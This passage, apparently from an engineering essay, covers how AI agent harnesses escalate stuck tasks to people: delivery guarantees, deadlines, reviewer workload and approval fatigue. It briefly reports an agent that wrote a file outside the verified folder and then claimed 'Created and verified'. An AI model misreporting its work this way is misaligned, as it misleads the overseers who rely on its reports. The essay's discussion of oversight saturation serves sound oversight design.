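| What the agents tried | Two versions of the code that alternate, each with the reviewer's objection |
| Evidence | Both requirements word for word, and the unedited test output |
| Current state | Latest code saved, nothing released |
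| Deadline | Without an answer by Friday noon, the old code stays in use and the ticket stays open |

The kind of answer matters because people often reply with a single word. When agents in Pochampally's experiment stopped to ask, the experimenters always answered "Yes, go ahead with that action." This settled 97.5% of simple permission questions but worked far less reliably for mixed ones. A "yes" from a manager would not settle the question in the table.

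Unedited output matters because a summary can hide the cause of a failure. In one experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, one provider's agent failed all four attempts on every task, while three other providers' agents succeeded on their first. The failing agent had been mistakenly configured without permission to write files. In a direct test, it created a file outside the folder that the verifier reads, then reported "Created and verified". Someone told only that four attempts had failed would probably have blamed the model.

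freeCodeCamp's tutorial sensibly displays the original promise next to the result. But its log records a pass for every model call that returns, so a reviewer of a loop that achieved nothing would see five passes before the failure. Approval prompts can be just as unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. The prompts typically showed a command without its effect on the files.

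### Can the harness be sure that the report arrived?

If messages can get lost, no exchange of them can make both sides certain that they agree. The two generals problem illustrates this. Generals A and B are on opposite sides of a valley and will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger. A proposes an attack at dawn and can't safely attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation but can't safely attack without knowing that it arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

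No finite number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan works and uses as few messages as possible. It must still work if the enemy captures the last messenger, so the generals don't need the last message. A shorter plan would then also work, which contradicts the assumption.

Escalation is easier because the harness and the manager don't have to act at the same moment. The harness can keep responsibility for the case and resend the report until it receives a confirmation. If each report has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If only the confirmation gets lost, the manager's system receives a duplicate report, which it can discard if every case has its own number.

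A durable queue does this resending automatically. It saves each message to disk before confirming receipt to the sender, and deletes it only when the recipient acknowledges it. If the acknowledgement doesn't come before a deadline, the queue delivers the message again. Amazon's queue service sets this deadline at 30 seconds by default, which is long enough for a program to copy the report into a ticket system but too short for a manager to respond. The harness therefore needs a confirmation from the ticket system within seconds and another from a person within hours, and the handover is complete only when the person confirms.

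A report can also be lost before it enters the queue. If the harness marks a run as finished and crashes before sending the report, it won't send the report after restarting because the run is already marked as finished. It can prevent this by recording the end of the run and the unsent report in one database transaction, so that the database saves both or neither. A separate process then sends every report still marked as unsent.

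Many queues move a message to a dead-letter queue after several failed deliveries so that it doesn't hold up the others. An escalated case moved there is again waiting where nobody may look, and Amazon's queue service deletes messages after four days by default. The arrival of any escalated case in a dead-letter queue should therefore trigger an alert to an engineer through a different channel.

### An alarm for results that never come

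If the harness loses a task or its machine fails permanently, it never writes a report for the queue to resend, and the first sign may be a complaint from whoever was waiting for the result. The ticket system can alert people sooner. It records a due time before it passes a ticket to the harness, and alerts the ticket's owner if neither an accepted result nor an escalated case has arrived by then.

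A team can set the due time from the harness's own limits. If a run can last at most two and a half hours, an alarm after three hours leaves half an hour for delivery. Unlike a watchdog, this alarm doesn't stop anything or need access to the agents. It should run on different machines from the harness and use a different messaging service, so that one outage can't disable both. The team can test it by regularly submitting a ticket that the harness deliberately drops.

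### When nobody answers

Once the report arrives, the run may still have to wait for an answer. Current frameworks pause runs well but leave the programmer to handle most of what happens during the wait. LangGraph saves a paused run and "waits indefinitely until you resume execution", according to LangChain's documentation. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run that needs approval for a tool call pauses and returns the pending requests, which the program must then show to somebody.

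AG-UI's *Interrupts*, the documentation of a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, describes ending the run with an "interrupt" outcome instead of pausing it. The user's program then starts a new run with the person's answer. Although the first run has terminated, the case is still unresolved, like a paused case in LangGraph.

People can also become part of a deadlock. tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* gives an invented example. Priya can't answer agent A's request without a fact from agent B, and Marcus can't answer agent B's request without a fact from agent A. Neither person knows about the other's request, and the work stalls for nineteen hours until a customer complains. A deadline on either request would have brought in someone else.

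A harness could send a reminder after an hour, try a second contact after four hours and apply a safe default after a day. If each contact independently misses 10% of requests, both will miss the same request 1% of the time. But two members of the same team may be on holiday at the same time, so the second contact should come from another team and have the authority to decide.

The safe default is usually to leave everything as it is, because a person can still make the change later. On the account-closing ticket, the harness would release nothing, although the old code may be breaking the privacy rule every day. Someone with authority over the work should therefore choose the default for each kind of task in advance. The default ends the run, but the case should stay on a list of open decisions with a named owner.

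### Twelve more cases every day

Reminders help little if the reviewers don't have enough time. Suppose a pipeline handles 2,000 tasks a day and escalates 3% of them. At 15 minutes each, the 60 cases need 15 hours of work. If the reviewers have 12 hours, they finish 48 cases, and the backlog grows by 12 a day. After 20 working days, 240 cases are waiting, and a new one waits five days. Applying the default after one day would keep the backlog short, but only by closing about 12 cases a day without an answer from a reviewer.

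The reviewers would barely keep up, with no spare capacity, if the pipeline escalated 2.4% of tasks or if each case took 12 minutes. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has four open cases on average, and one who is busy 95% of the time has nineteen.

Related cases should reach a human together. If a checker that every task uses breaks, escalating each task separately would produce up to 2,000 cases and 500 hours of work, while a single report about the checker would take 15 minutes to handle.

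The order in which a person answers agents' questions also matters. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search for a missing fact, continue with other work or ask the person. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The paper shows that no ranking based on each task separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others.

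The rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed. If only the person can supply the answers and the agents have no other work, answering the most urgent question first is enough.

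### Tired reviewers

People who receive too many requests read them less carefully. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited an estimate that 85–99% of medical device alarms required no action, and warned that staff stop responding to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

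The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue, although testers who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had allowed all actions without prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed long before a failure gets through.

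These findings concern approvals, which a tired person can give by clicking "approve" to dismiss a prompt. An escalated case, such as the account-closing ticket, requires a choice. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. This suggests that people pay more attention to real decisions, though plans may also contain more to object to. Fatigue probably affects escalated cases less, as long as the report doesn't recommend an answer that the person can accept with one click.

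By default, Claude Code also switches from its automatic check back to manual approval by a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. That prevents an endless series of blocked attempts, but the person then gets the same kind of prompt that most of the testers approved.

### Too many escalations or too few?

Escalating more cases can make a system less safe if the reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional case, down to a minimum of 20%. The cases were drawn from 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when the system escalated every action, and 42% got through when it escalated 64% of all actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no human reviewer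 took part, so these figures can't be used to choose an escalation rate.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions. That is sensible for approvals, because a harmless action can go ahead without a person, but not for stuck tasks, which will stay unfinished if nobody receives them. To reduce the human workload, a designer has to resolve more cases before escalation or make each escalated case quicker to handle.

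Another attempt sometimes saves a reviewer's time. If 15 minutes of that time cost $15 and an attempt costs 50 cents, another attempt is worth making while it has more than a one-in-thirty chance of correctly resolving the case. Wang and colleagues give a formula for this chance when the agent is searching for a missing fact. Let *p* be the probability that the fact is in the company's records, and α the probability that a search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

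*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ).

If *p* and α are both 50%, the first five searches have success rates of 25%, 17%, 10%, 5.6% and 2.9%. At these prices, the agent should search four times and then ask. It should ask sooner if the person is slow to reply and the agent has other work to do in the meantime.

Sorting cases by importance reduces the total time needed to handle them. Suppose 40 of the 60 daily cases concern minor tasks. The harness could put those in a daily list, where each takes five minutes, and send only the other 20 as full cases. The total handling time would fall from 15 hours to 8 hours and 20 minutes.

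The reviewers could then spend some of the remaining time checking work that the verifier accepted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists such audits among its remedies, along with moving reviewers between tasks and keeping people from approving work that benefits them. Checking ten of the 1,940 accepted tasks a day would take two and a half hours and bring the total review time to just under eleven hours. If 2% of the accepted work were wrong, the checks would find about one mistake a week.
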